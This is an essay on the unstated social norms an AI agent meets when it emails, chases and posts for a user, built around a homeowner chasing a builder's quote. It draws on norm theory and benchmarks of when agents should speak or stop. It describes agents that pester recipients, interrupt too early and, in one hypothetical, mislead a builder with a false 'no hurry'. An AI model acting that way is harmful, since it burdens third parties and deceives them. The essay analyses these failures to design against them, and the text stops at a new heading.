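# Unstated norms of timing, tone and escalation for AI agents that act on someone's behalf

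## Delegated agents and unstated expectations

A delegated agent is an AI system that acts towards other people on behalf of a particular person or organisation, for example by sending emails, chasing replies, booking meetings or posting in group chats. Older software carried out single operations specified by the user, whereas a delegated agent starts from a goal. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to fit the afternoon's meetings around a dentist's appointment. The agent reads the calendar, writes to the other attendees and proposes new times. It can also act unprompted when an important message comes in, and it can work on a task for weeks, retrying and following up. Other people then rely on the messages it has sent them.

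Every such task involves an agent, a user and a recipient. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the recipient is the person it contacts, who usually did not choose to deal with an agent. Lawyers have long had a framework for arrangements of this kind. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the US common law. Under the Restatement's definition, an agency relationship exists when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) may act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, so that the agent's acts change the principal's legal position towards third parties. The user corresponds to the principal and the recipient to the third party.

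AI systems are not, for the most part, agents in this legal sense. Cheong and colleagues point out that several companies and the user share control over an AI system's behaviour, and that software has no assets or reputation to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. Desai and Riedl also advise against applying the doctrine directly, and use it instead to specify harms for engineers to design against. But the doctrine is useful for seeing what an agent owes to whom. A human agent owes the principal loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure. Towards third parties, the agent mainly has to avoid wrongs such as fraud, misrepresentation and negligence, which do not include sending a reminder too soon.

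Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to get a quote for a kitchen extension from the builder their architect recommended. The agent emails the builder at nine on Monday morning and has no answer by Wednesday. It doesn't know that the builder runs a two-person firm, spends the day on site and deals with messages in the evening. The agent has access to the homeowner's email account, the builder's mobile number and a group chat with the homeowner, the architect and the builder. It could wait, send one reminder or six, text the builder at eleven at night, ask in the group chat whether the builder is still in business, or bring up online reviews. The homeowner's instruction rules out none of these, and several might well produce a quote.

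### What makes an expectation a social norm

Most people would say that some of those moves are simply not done. A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives this idea an exact form, in which a norm consists of nothing more than the beliefs and preferences of the people who live by it. The definition is in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. Take a rule *R*, a type of situation *S* and a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* meets two conditions:

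- **Contingency.** Each of these people knows that the rule exists and that it covers situations of type *S*.
- **Conditional preference.** Each of them prefers to follow the rule, provided that they believe enough others in *P* follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough others expect them to follow it too (a *normative expectation*).

Some people conform to a normative expectation alone, because they find it reasonable. Others conform only if they also think that breaking the norm may bring a sanction, meaning any penalty a group imposes, from silence to exclusion.

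Bicchieri also requires *S* to be a situation in which people's interests conflict but everyone can gain from restraint. Reminders fit this description. Suppose two customers want quotes from the same builder, and each can either wait quietly or chase the builder every hour. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one chases, that customer goes to the front of the queue and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both chase, the builder spends the day answering messages and each customer gets 1. These are the payoffs of the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma. Chasing gives each customer a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two narrowly self-interested customers both chase and end up with 1 each.

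Customers who follow a norm of waiting rank the same outcomes differently. They most prefer that both wait, then that both chase, then that they chase while the other waits, and least of all that they wait while the other chases. Each customer therefore does best by doing whatever the other does. Their choices now depend on what they expect of each other, which is why expectations matter so much in the definition.

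Suppose the agent had sent its first reminder at ten on Monday, one hour after the original email. The candidate rule is that a customer with a non-urgent request gives the other side at least a working day to reply. For this to be a social norm, householders would have to know the rule and know that it doesn't apply to emergencies such as a burst pipe. They would also have to believe that other customers generally wait and that builders think customers ought to. And they would have to wait because of those beliefs, so that a householder who learned that everyone else chases hourly would stop waiting. If a large share of householders meets these conditions, the one-hour reminder breaches a social norm. It does not if householders wait only because they know that builders don't read email while working on a roof, since they would then wait whatever anyone else did or thought.

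Whether a reminder comes too soon can also depend on the group. Among engineers repairing a failed server, an hour may be too long to wait before sending one. The claim that "one hour is too soon" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the group and the subject.

An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether it follows a norm. An agent with a fixed 48-hour timer may conform to the norm among householders, but it does not follow that norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the timer would stay the same even if the expectations changed completely. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on societies of language-model agents, similarly argues that researchers in its field have tended to treat agents' convergence on one behaviour as evidence of a norm, without measuring the expectations that would distinguish a norm from other causes of the same behaviour.

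Under this definition, people drop a norm once they see enough others break it, because their preference for following it is conditional. Bicchieri cites laboratory games in which cooperation starts high and falls steeply as soon as some players defect. If agents began sending hourly follow-ups for many customers, the customers who write their own emails would have less reason to wait. A delegated agent that breaks a norm could therefore also weaken it among other people, though this is an inference from the theory and researchers have not measured it in inboxes.

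### Preferences, instructions, laws and regularities

Many patterns in a mailbox look like norms, but some are preferences and others are instructions. A preference is what one person wants, and it binds nobody else. The homeowner may like emails without a greeting, but this doesn't matter to the builder until he receives one and finds it curt. An instruction such as "Chase him every Monday" binds the agent because the user has authority over it, but it doesn't change what the builder expects.

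Laws are enforced through formal sanctions, while social norms, as Bicchieri describes them, are enforced through gossip, open censure or ostracism, and sometimes not at all. The US CAN-SPAM Act requires commercial senders to stop emailing people who opt out, whether or not anyone in the trade expects compliance, but no statute sets how long a homeowner must wait before contacting a builder again.

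Other patterns of behaviour are mere regularities. Many emails end with the line "Sent from my iPhone", and nobody minds when one does not. In Bicchieri's example, people in Pittsburgh wear winter coats and expect their neighbours to do the same, but they wear them because of the cold, not because of that expectation. The distinction matters for any system that learns from records of what people did. *Cultural Compass* (2026), a framework for detecting norm violations in conversations with AI, notes that the word "norm" can mean either a shared expectation or a group's observed average behaviour. An agent that has learned the average gap between an email and its first reminder has not necessarily learned whether recipients would resent a shorter one.

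Conventions are harder to separate from norms, and can turn into them. People follow a pure convention out of self-interest. A trader who makes the wrong hand signal on the exchange floor loses her own deal, and no one blames her. People do blame a reckless driver, because he endangers others. Bicchieri argues that conventions tend to become social norms when breaking them burdens others. Replying in the same email thread probably began as a convenience, but a sender who opens a new thread for each reminder burdens the builder, who then has to hunt for the drawings.

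### Why these norms stay tacit

A tacit norm is a social norm that people follow and enforce but seldom state. Stating all of these norms would not fix the problem, because people need further understandings to apply a written rule. Whittle and Mueller, in *Ethnomethodology*, retell a case that the sociologist Stewart Clegg observed on a building site. The joiners' contracts said that they should not work in inclement weather. Nobody had specified how bad the weather had to be, so the joiners invoked the clause and took a break whenever they judged that it was bad enough. An agent told "Do not chase too soon" would likewise have to judge what counts as too soon, but without the experience the joiners had from years on site. Each attempt to make the rule more precise (one day, except for emergencies, except when the recipient promised an answer by noon) adds terms that also need interpretation.

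Each group would also need its own list. Bicchieri contrasts an office where casual Friday is an optional fashion with a Los Angeles gang that may punish a member for wearing the wrong clothes. The behaviour is of the same kind in both groups, and only the expectations differ.

People also can't easily report the norms they follow, because much compliance is automatic. In Bicchieri's account, a person in a new situation quickly matches it to similar ones and does what seems normal there, becoming aware of the beliefs behind the behaviour only when something challenges them. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because people comply with them by not acting. An agent that reads ten years of a homeowner's email will find the reminders the homeowner sent, but not the ones they thought about sending and held back.

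The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied unstated rules by breaking them and watching how people reacted, in what became known as breaching experiments. In one, the experimenter played noughts and crosses and drew a mark across the line between two squares. Opponents protested that this was against the rules, but, as *Garfinkel's Praxeological "Experiments"* (2024) observes, nobody had stated that rule before the move.

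In a better-known exercise that bears directly on tone, Garfinkel asked students to spend between 15 minutes and an hour at home behaving like boarders: polite, formal in address, impersonal, and silent unless spoken to. Harvey (2012), in *Researching the Real World*, reports that nine of the 49 students could not carry it out. Some of the other students' families reacted with astonishment, embarrassment or anger and asked whether the student was ill. Most were not amused even after the explanation. The students were courteous throughout, but they broke an expectation about how much courtesy belongs between parents and children. An agent that writes to the homeowner's sister like a solicitor would break a similar expectation.

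Garfinkel called these demonstrations rather than proper experiments, describing them as "aids to a sluggish imagination". They had no control groups, and students reported on their own families. They are good evidence that unstated expectations exist and that people react sharply to a breach, but they don't provide rates or establish how long to wait for a builder.

Another of Garfinkel's exercises shows why an agent can't simply ask about everything it is unsure of. He had students demand clarification of ordinary remarks. In a case that Harvey reproduces, a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, and the student asked what she meant. She was momentarily stunned, then hostile. An agent that responds to "I'll get to it next week" by asking what "next week" means risks the same reaction.

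### Who gives the feedback and who bears the cost

Someone who chases a builder too hard usually notices when the builder becomes less friendly, and waits longer next time. When an agent does the chasing, the user gives the instructions and later tells the agent whether it did well. But if the agent breaks an unstated norm, much of the harm falls on the recipient, who seldom tells the agent about it.

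Suppose the agent sends the builder a reminder every hour and the quote arrives on Thursday. The homeowner is delighted, but the builder has added ten per cent for a difficult customer or has told the architect what this client is like. If no quote arrives, the homeowner can't tell whether the builder is offended or just busy. Any sanction falls on the homeowner, who did not write the messages, and the agent gets either praise or no information. Recipients tend to keep quiet about an agent's violations, which is a serious problem because *NormGym* (2026) found in tests that language-model agents learn a community's norms only from their own violations and not by watching others.

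People often don't object to bad manners, even face to face. When Stanley Milgram's students pushed into queues around New York in the 1980s, a lone intruder met an objection only 54 per cent of the time. A builder with forty unread messages has even less reason to write back and explain what was wrong with an agent's last one. In an earlier study, Milgram sent students to ask subway passengers for their seats, and many of the students felt so anxious and embarrassed that they could not get the words out. A human assistant whose employer wants a fourth reminder sent by lunchtime will feel some of the same discomfort, and may suggest waiting until tomorrow. Software lacks this inhibition, so someone has to build the hesitation into an agent.

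Measures of success can hide the disruption an agent causes, just as a satisfied user can. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five agents a private calendar and had them schedule five meetings in turn, with a penalty for every existing commitment they moved. The researchers could compute the schedule with the lowest total penalty, so they knew how much of the disruption was avoidable. When the penalty varied between commitments, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick each placed about 77 per cent of their meetings, so anyone counting only meetings would have rated them as equals. But GPT-5.4 Mini's avoidable penalty averaged 1.49 per game, and Llama 4 Maverick's 0.24. Newer models have since overtaken both. The disruption here fell on people whom agents represented, so the figures do not measure harm to an outsider like the builder, and in the builder's case no one can compute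 an ideal schedule for comparison.

What recipients expect of an agent, as opposed to a person, is itself in dispute. *Cultural Compass* observes that earlier work on language models and social norms covers only norms between humans. Between humans, at least, the expectations that the builder's silence brings into play are familiar ones:

| Group | Expectation | In the builder's case |
|---|---|---|
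| Timing | Hour of contact: when a message may arrive | Whether a text at 11 p.m. is acceptable |
| Timing | Follow-up cadence: the number and spacing of reminders sent after an unanswered message | How long to leave Monday's email, and how many reminders to send |
| Timing | Meaning of silence: when no answer amounts to a refusal | Whether the builder is busy or does not want the job |
| Timing | Turn-taking: when to speak in a group | Whether to raise the quote in the chat with the architect |
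| Tone | Register: the level of formality and the style of language suited to a relationship and occasion | First name or surname, two lines or a formal letter |
| Tone | Blame: how far a reminder may suggest fault | "In case this got buried" or "You have not replied" |
| Escalation | External escalation: raising the pressure on the recipient | Copying in the architect, or threatening a bad review |
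| Escalation | Internal escalation: handing a decision back to the user instead of acting | Asking the homeowner whether to try another builder |

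## When to send, how long to wait and when to speak in a group

The homeowner's agent has to decide what time to message the builder, how many days to wait before sending a reminder, and when to bring up the quote in the group chat with the architect. It can get one of these right and another wrong, for example by waiting a week to send a reminder and then sending it at 11 p.m. The evidence for each decision also differs. Psychologists have studied how people interpret the hour a message is sent, email providers have records of how fast people reply, a few communities have written down how long to wait, and several benchmarks from 2026 test whether models speak at the right time in a group.

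### The hour of arrival

People who receive a message outside working hours tend to read more urgency into it than the sender intended. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) reports eight preregistered studies that randomly assigned 4,004 participants to the role of sender or receiver. In the first, 739 employees of a public organisation in Spain recalled non-urgent emails they had sent or received on evenings and weekends, and rated from 1 to 7 how far the sender expected an immediate answer. Receivers gave an average of 3.64 and senders 2.63.

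Either senders or receivers could be wrong. In a supplementary study, neutral observers gave ratings between the two groups' but closer to the senders', which suggests that both groups err and receivers err more. The evidence is less clear on whether the problem is specific to evenings and weekends. One study found a similar gap during working hours, but two later studies found a larger gap outside working hours.

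A short note from the sender saying that an email is not urgent helps. In the last study, the instructions told every participant that the email was not urgent, but for some the email also ended with a line saying so and inviting an answer at any time. Outside working hours, the line lowered receivers' average rating from 3.82 to 2.97, close to the senders' 2.82.

An agent often finishes a draft late at night because that is when the user gave the instruction. It can hold the message until a better hour or add a line saying there is no hurry, but that line has to be true. If the agent writes "no hurry" at 11 p.m. and sends a reminder at nine the next morning, it has misled the builder. This builder deals with his messages in the evening, so an email at 7 p.m. may suit him better than one at 10 a.m. The studies covered real or imagined emails between colleagues, but not text messages, which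 make a phone buzz on the bedside table and are probably worse.

### How long people take to reply

Most email replies come quickly. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, analysed messages between 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users. Half of all replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90 per cent within a day, and the most common delay was two minutes. A small number of very late replies raised the mean to about 19 hours.

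Reply times vary with the person and the message. Teenagers took a median of 13 minutes to reply, and people over 50 took 47. Replies took 28 minutes from phones and 62 from desktop computers. An attachment in the original message raised the median from 32 minutes to 56, so an agent that sends the builder a set of drawings should expect to wait longer. Messages that arrived at night or on a weekend also got slower replies.

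These figures are less useful for timing a reminder than they look. They cover only pairs who had each sent the other at least five replies, so they exclude a first email to a builder. They also leave out messages that never got a reply. On days when people received around 100 emails, they answered less than 5 per cent of them, compared with about a quarter on quiet days, but the replies they did send came faster.

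The meaning of a day's silence therefore depends on how likely a reply was in the first place. Suppose 90 per cent of replies arrive within a day. If the homeowner's email had a 50 per cent chance of getting a reply, the probability of hearing nothing on the first day is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the probability that a reply is still coming is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. If the builder nearly always replies, with an initial chance of 90 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47 per cent. A reminder after one day makes more sense in the first case, although the reply times are the same in both.

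A person's past reply times are the best guide to how fast they will reply. Kooti and colleagues trained a classifier to tell immediate replies (within 15 minutes) from slow ones (after more than 164 minutes), and it was right 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Of the 83 features they considered, the replier's own median reply time was the most informative. An agent with a year of emails from the builder should use those and ignore the population average. Even then, a forecast would not settle when to send the reminder, because the builder's typical reply time does not establish how long it is appropriate to wait.

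### Waiting times that communities have written down

Some groups have put the norm in writing. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, review proposed changes ("patches") by email, so someone whose patch goes unanswered is in much the same position as the homeowner. In *How long to wait on patches?*, LaPlante (2006) asked the other developers how long it was "acceptable" to wait before resending about eight small typo fixes he had submitted over several weeks. He had found no answer in the project's list of frequently asked questions.

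Eight years later, Cernekee (2014), in *Documentation*, proposed telling contributors roughly how long to wait, because some were reposting their work before reviewers had finished reading the first version. A revision of the guide posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (2014) later that month set a minimum of one week before resubmitting a patch or "pinging" reviewers, and possibly longer at busy times. The new text replaced a list of reasons why a patch might have received no response, which gave "You are being annoying" as the last reason.

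Another of Cernekee's patches asked contributors to send only urgent work during the merge window, the period just after a new kernel version comes out. According to Zack Brown in *Zack's Kernel News*, the developer Christoph Hellwig objected that contributors had no reason to hold back ordinary patches, since maintainers could easily queue them.

The appropriate wait also varies within the project. Mark Brown (2023) changed the typical wait for first comments in the general guide from "a week or so" to two to three weeks, because the new figure fits more of the kernel. Networking developers work faster and sort most patches within 48 hours. Kicinski (2023) revised their guide, reasoning that 95 per cent of the time there is no point in waiting longer once a discussion has been idle for a week. The same edit removed a warning that asking a maintainer for a status update was likely to get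 the patch ignored.

An agent that contributes to such a project should find the relevant guide and follow it. These guides are unusually good evidence of what recipients want, because recipients helped write them. They still leave some judgement to the sender, such as how much longer to wait when a guide says "longer at busy times". Few builders publish a guide, and the nearest substitute is to ask in the first email when to check back.

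### Why agents lose track of a wait

A language model does not run between messages, so unlike a person waiting for a reply, it does not notice the days go by. Other software calls it for events such as a new email, a question from the user or an alarm, and each time it works from whatever text that software supplies. A note that the agent emailed a builder on Monday reads the same on Tuesday as it does a month later. To time a reminder, the agent needs an alarm to start it and a clock to give it the date, and it must use that date when deciding what to do.

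Models often fail at the last step. For *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (November 2026), Su, Wang and colleagues wrote conversations in Chinese in which a user has booked an appointment, such as a medical check-up or a visa interview, and the assistant has notes on how to prepare. The user later returns and asks how to plan the evening. They kept the record and the question the same and varied the date from 15 days before the appointment to 120 days after it. They collected 940 responses from five models under five conditions, which differed in how the model could learn the date.

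In one condition, the model had to look up the date with a clock tool. Four of the five models did so in 105 of 112 conversations held after the appointment, yet 42 of the 92 resulting answers that could be scored still treated the appointment as upcoming. The fifth model never called the clock in these conversations and made the same mistake in 25 of 26 scored answers.

Across three of the conditions, the researchers examined 346 answers from the four models that display their reasoning. In 342 of them, the reasoning included the fact that the appointment's date had passed, but 116 of those 342 final answers still treated the appointment as upcoming.

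Some of these failures reused the old plan almost word for word. On 5 June, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that the check-up on 6 May had passed, then told the user to copy down the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow. Other answers gave a detailed checklist of documents and fasting rules for an appointment that had long passed. In others, the model checked the clock at the start of its turn and then wrote advice that didn't fit the date. When the researchers inserted the clock reading themselves, errors rose with the length of the gap, from 18 of 93 answers after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

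Not all models have this weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 20 of 24 answers after checking the clock, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21. The error is also easy to fix without changing the model. Putting the current date in the user's message reduced errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. Adding a note comparing the two dates and stating whether the appointment had passed reduced them from 73 to 0 in 123 cases.

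Ordinary code can write such a note, and scheduling software has long done similar work. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that interpreted dates relative to when each email was sent, so "tomorrow" in a message written yesterday meant today. In the builder's case, a few lines of code could write a note for the model saying that its email is nine days old and that the date the builder promised for the quote passed five days ago.

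Even with the note's help, 102 of the 189 scored answers contained words that suggested the user's appointment was over, although the record did not show whether the user had gone. The count includes hedged wording, so it overstates the error. An agent chasing a quote could make a similar mistake. Once Friday has passed, it may conclude that the builder broke his promise, when he had actually phoned the homeowner on Thursday. Su and colleagues tested advice to the user, not reminders to other people, so it is unknown how often this happens in practice.

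### Predicting a reasonable delay

Other researchers have trained models to estimate how long a pause should be. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *From What to Respond to When to Respond*, note that about 40 per cent of replies in large collections of real messages are delayed, whereas chatbots always answer at once. Their benchmark, TimelyChat, contains 324 synthetic dialogues in which the right delay depends on what one of the speakers is doing. For example, a speaker who has just left to walk the dog should send her next message after roughly the time a walk takes.

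The researchers first had general-purpose models predict whether the next message should be instant or delayed. The models, which included GPT-4o and are all old now, had F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.33. (F1 combines the share of predicted delays that are correct with the share of real delays that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.) They tended to predict too many delays. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o found 85 per cent of the real delays but also predicted one for 62 per cent of the messages that should have been instant. A much smaller model trained on 55,000 synthetic dialogues scored 0.79. Part of its advantage probably comes from the researchers having built the training and test dialogues in the same way.

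The aim is to pick a rough time range rather than an exact minute, and a reminder needs nothing more precise. This kind of inference can use information that reply statistics miss. If the builder writes that he will be on a roof until four, an agent should be able to work out that a reminder at two is pointless, whatever his median reply time.

### A threshold for speaking

In a group chat, the agent has to decide after every message whether to speak, and usually nobody has asked it anything. LookOut faced a similar decision about whether to offer help with scheduling each time the user opened an email. Horvitz derived a general rule for such decisions from expected utility.

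Suppose the homeowner and the architect are discussing the width of the kitchen, and the agent sees that they are using an old drawing. They may need to know this, or they may be looking at the old drawing on purpose. Let *p* be the probability that they want the information. There are four possible outcomes, and the agent's designer gives each a value between 0 and 1. The numbers here are only for illustration:

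| | Help is wanted | Help is not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent speaks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Agent stays silent | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The expected value of speaking is 0.9*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), and the expected value of silence is 0.4*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 0.5*p* = 0.3(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.375. The agent should speak above that probability and stay silent below it.

The 0.3 in this equation is the cost of a needless interruption (1.0 − 0.7), and the 0.5 is the cost of a missed chance to help (0.9 − 0.4). If *C* stands for the first and *M* for the second, the threshold is

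*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *M*).

So the agent should need more confidence before speaking when interruptions are more harmful, and less when silence is more harmful. If the group is about to order windows based on the old drawing, *M* is large, and even a small chance that nobody has noticed justifies a message.

Horvitz wrote the rule for a program with one user. In a group, an unwanted message takes up everyone's attention. If the extra readers double *C* to 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55, so an agent that is 50 per cent sure should no longer speak. Someone also has to decide whose costs count. A designer who counts only the homeowner's will set the threshold too low for the builder and the architect.

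LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted help. Asking is less useful than helping when help is wanted, but less annoying when it is not. If asking is worth 0.8 when help is wanted and 0.9 when it is not, then with the original numbers silence is best when *p* is below 0.2, asking is best between 0.2 and about 0.67, and speaking without asking first is best above that. If the user ignored the question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz compared the intended manner to that of a courteous butler.

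Recent systems often use a threshold without basing it on how bad each kind of error would be. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that watches a user's activity on a computer and calls a language model when it puts the probability that help is warranted at 0.5 or more. If those probabilities are accurate, 0.5 is the right threshold only if a needless interruption is exactly as bad as a missed chance to help. Using a separate model to make the decision did improve the results, however. When the language model Qwen3-8B decided for itself, it caught 99 per cent of the opportunities to help (its recall), but only 15 per cent of its offers were warranted (its precision). When the small model decided, precision rose to 57 per cent and recall was 97 per cent.

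### How well models pick the moment

Horvitz's formula compares speaking now with not speaking. In a conversation the agent can also speak later, and if a better moment is likely to come, it should wait even when *p* is above the threshold. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Its benchmark, PITCH, published in October 2026, uses the judgements of the people who took part in the conversations.

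Groups of two to four people chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes, either discussing a research topic or planning a trip or event. They then reread the chat and wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as a price or a clarification. For each message, group members separately marked the best turn for it to appear and the earliest and latest acceptable turns, or said it should not appear. The study included 89 participants, 35 conversations, 384 suggested messages and 1,091 judgements.

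The models only had to decide where each message belonged, not write it. When given the full transcript, they chose a turn in 57.8 per cent of cases that at least one participant had called ideal. In a more realistic test, the researchers revealed the conversation one turn at a time and asked at each turn whether to post the message, with the first "yes" counting as final. Accuracy fell to an average of 19.0 per cent, and the best configuration, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 32.8 per cent.

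When the models clearly mistimed a message, they almost always sent it too early. They posted 46.4 per cent of messages earlier than any participant considered acceptable, and 1.0 per cent later than any participant considered acceptable. On average, they spoke 27 per cent of the way through the conversation, while participants placed the same messages about halfway through.

The live task makes early errors more likely because the model has to say "no" at every turn until the right one arrives. A model with a 5 per cent chance of a wrong "yes" at each turn has a 72 per cent chance of having spoken by turn 25. People who had not been in the chats also found the task hard. They chose an ideal turn 23.7 per cent of the time and were too early 39.7 per cent of the time. An agent in a real group chat also has to decide at every turn whether to speak, so it faces the same difficulty.

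But the models also seem to decide whether to post on the wrong grounds. Wang and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind the decisions to post. In 92.8 per cent of cases the reasoning was that the message was relevant to the current turn, and it explicitly mentioned waiting in only 0.14 per cent. Letting the models see five turns ahead barely helped, raising accuracy to 22.4 per cent.

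PITCH provides much more evidence about when to speak than about whether to speak. Participants had written the messages to be useful, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgements were that a message should not appear. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) puts more weight on silence. It uses 3,244 points in conversations, mostly from software discussions on GitHub and transcripts of meetings, with 800 synthetic examples added. Half of these points are labelled as ones where an agent should say nothing.

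Their system, also called ProACT, first checks whether the group has run into one of eight kinds of trouble, such as a forgotten constraint or an argument that keeps repeating. If it finds none, or if the participants are already resolving the problem, it stays silent. Otherwise it picks a set of instructions for that kind of trouble and writes a short message. At the points labelled for silence, GPT-5.4 replied every time without ProACT and 39.3 per cent of the time with it.

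The comparison somewhat favours ProACT, because the researchers had the plain model generate the next assistant message, and a chat model asked for a message will normally write one. Even 39.3 per cent is high, since an agent interrupting at that rate would do so about 20 times in a 50-turn conversation where nobody needed it.

The labels are also weaker evidence than those in PITCH. Language models proposed them, two doctoral students reviewed the doubtful cases, and another language model judged the results. The judge found nothing wrong with 65 per cent of the plain model's replies at points labelled for silence, and accepted 83.5 per cent of ProACT's silences at points labelled for a message. With this much disagreement between the labels and the judge, it is hard to tell how many of the remaining errors are real.

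A narrower task makes timing easier to judge. In *Jarvis*, Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) built an agent that joins spoken meetings and corrects factual mistakes about a document it received in advance. It keeps a list of open problems and speaks only if one persists for a few turns, so that people have a chance to correct themselves. In synthetic discussions, it stayed silent in 97 per cent of the cases where the group fixed its own mistake, and it stepped in for 77 per cent of the mistakes that nobody fixed. The agent waits because of a fixed rule in its software, whereas waiting was almost absent from the models' reasoning in PITCH. However, the method depends on having a document to check against, so it would not help an agent decide when to ask a builder about his quote in front of the architect.

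### Why there is no single right moment

The participants in PITCH often disagreed about the ideal turn for a message. They all chose the same turn for only 30 per cent of the messages. For half of the messages their choices were no more than two turns apart, but for one in ten they were at least 19 turns apart. When participants looked at the others' choices and reconsidered their own, they kept their original turn 85 per cent of the time, so carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement.

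A message often had more than one good place. In one chat, a suggestion about snacks fitted both when food first came up and when the group returned to it much later. People agreed more on where a message belonged when something in the conversation called for it, such as a direct question about a bus fare.

A benchmark that accepts only one correct turn would therefore count many reasonable choices as errors. Two members of a group chose the same ideal turn only 40.6 per cent of the time, so even someone who was in the conversation would do badly on such a test. It is fairer to accept any turn within the window that participants found acceptable. For 77 per cent of the messages, everybody in the group accepted at least one of the same turns, although the shared window was typically only three turns long.

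For the other 23 per cent, someone would have found any choice of turn badly timed. Better prediction cannot remove that conflict, but the agent can make a mistimed message less disruptive. Jarvis has a mode in which it raises a virtual hand, which is Horvitz's option of asking, and speaks only when invited. Most of the 23 people who tried the system in live meetings preferred this to having it speak directly.

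The participants in PITCH were mostly students and researchers in the United States who chatted in small groups of equals. People with conflicting interests may well agree less. The architect might welcome a question about the quote as soon as the drawings come up, while the builder might prefer that nobody raise it in the group.

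## Whether to make contact and when to stop asking

Even a well-timed reminder can be excessive. Suppose two weeks have passed, the agent has emailed the builder and reminded him once, and the homeowner still wants a quote. Whether the agent should write again depends on what the builder has told it so far and how much another message would burden him.

### Silence, "not right now", "no" and "stop"

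A recipient can hold back what an agent wants in several ways. Silence is the lack of any answer. A soft refusal declines for the moment ("not right now"). An explicit no declines the request itself, and a standing request not to be contacted asks the sender to stay away altogether. Each of these leaves the agent free to do something different:

| Signal | In the builder's case | What the agent may do | What it may not do |
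|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No answer to Monday's email | Send a reminder, if one is still worth its cost | Assume that he has agreed or refused |
| Soft refusal | "Flat out until March" | Write once in March | Write in February |
| Explicit no | "This job isn't for me" | Thank him and tell the homeowner | Ask again about the extension |
| Standing request | "Please stop contacting me" | Confirm, if he asks for confirmation | Contact him about anything, through any channel |

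Whether the agent may contact the builder again depends on what he has restricted. "Until March" restricts the date. "This job isn't for me" restricts the subject, so the homeowner could still ask him next year to mend a gutter. "Please stop contacting me" covers every subject and applies to anyone else acting for the homeowner, including a second agent that handles invoices. If the builder's scaffolding then starts to come loose, someone has to tell him, but the homeowner, not the agent, should make the decision to contact him.

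Replies are often ambiguous. "Bit snowed under, sorry" might come from a builder who would like the job in spring, or from one who is politely declining. The agent can ask once, in a way that makes refusing easy: "Shall I check back in April, or would you rather we found someone else?" If he doesn't answer, the agent should treat that as a no. If he did want the job, the homeowner loses one quote, which another builder can supply, whereas asking again could mean pestering someone who has already refused. Wording is also an unreliable guide across cultures, because in some a first refusal is not final.

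If the builder says he can't visit on Tuesday, he has refused only that proposal and expects the agent to suggest another day.

### A stopping rule

For silence, the agent needs a way to decide when to give up. Let *p* be the chance that the next message brings a reply, and *V* the value of that reply to the user. The message also has a cost to the recipient, *C*ᵣ, and a cost to the user's standing, *C*ᵤ, which includes what the builder tells the architect. The agent should send the message only if

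*pV* > *C*ᵣ + *C*ᵤ.

This is the reasoning behind Horvitz's threshold for interrupting, applied to a series of messages. Suppose a reply is worth 100 units. The other figures here are also only illustrative:

| Message | Chance of a reply | Expected value | Combined cost | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First email | 30% | 30 | 2 | Yes |
| First reminder | 15% | 15 | 4 | Yes |
| Second reminder | 5% | 5 | 8 | No |
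| Third reminder | 2% | 2 | 16 | No |

The rule allows the first email and one reminder. With each further message, the chance of a reply falls, because most people who were going to answer have already done so, and the irritation grows. As long as both trends continue, once one message fails the test, all later ones will fail it too, so the agent does not have to plan several messages ahead. If the agent learns something new, such as that the builder has been on holiday, it should estimate the chance of a reply again.

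Now suppose the agent counts only its own cost of sending an email, say 0.01 units. The third reminder has an expected value of 2 units, so the agent sends it. It would stop only if the chance of a reply fell below 1 in 10,000. If the chance levels off at 1 in 1,000 because people occasionally clear out an old inbox, each further message has an expected value of 0.1 units, ten times its cost, so the agent never stops.

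The costs are hard to estimate and can even be negative, because a builder who wants the work and has lost the email will be glad of a reminder. A user who wants something badly enough could also justify almost any number of reminders by setting its value high. If the homeowner insists that the quote is worth 1,000 units, the expected values become 300, 150, 50 and 20, and all four messages pass. An explicit no or a standing request therefore has to end the series, whatever the value. The formula then applies only to silence and to soft refusals whose date has passed.

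### Learning when to give up on a sales call

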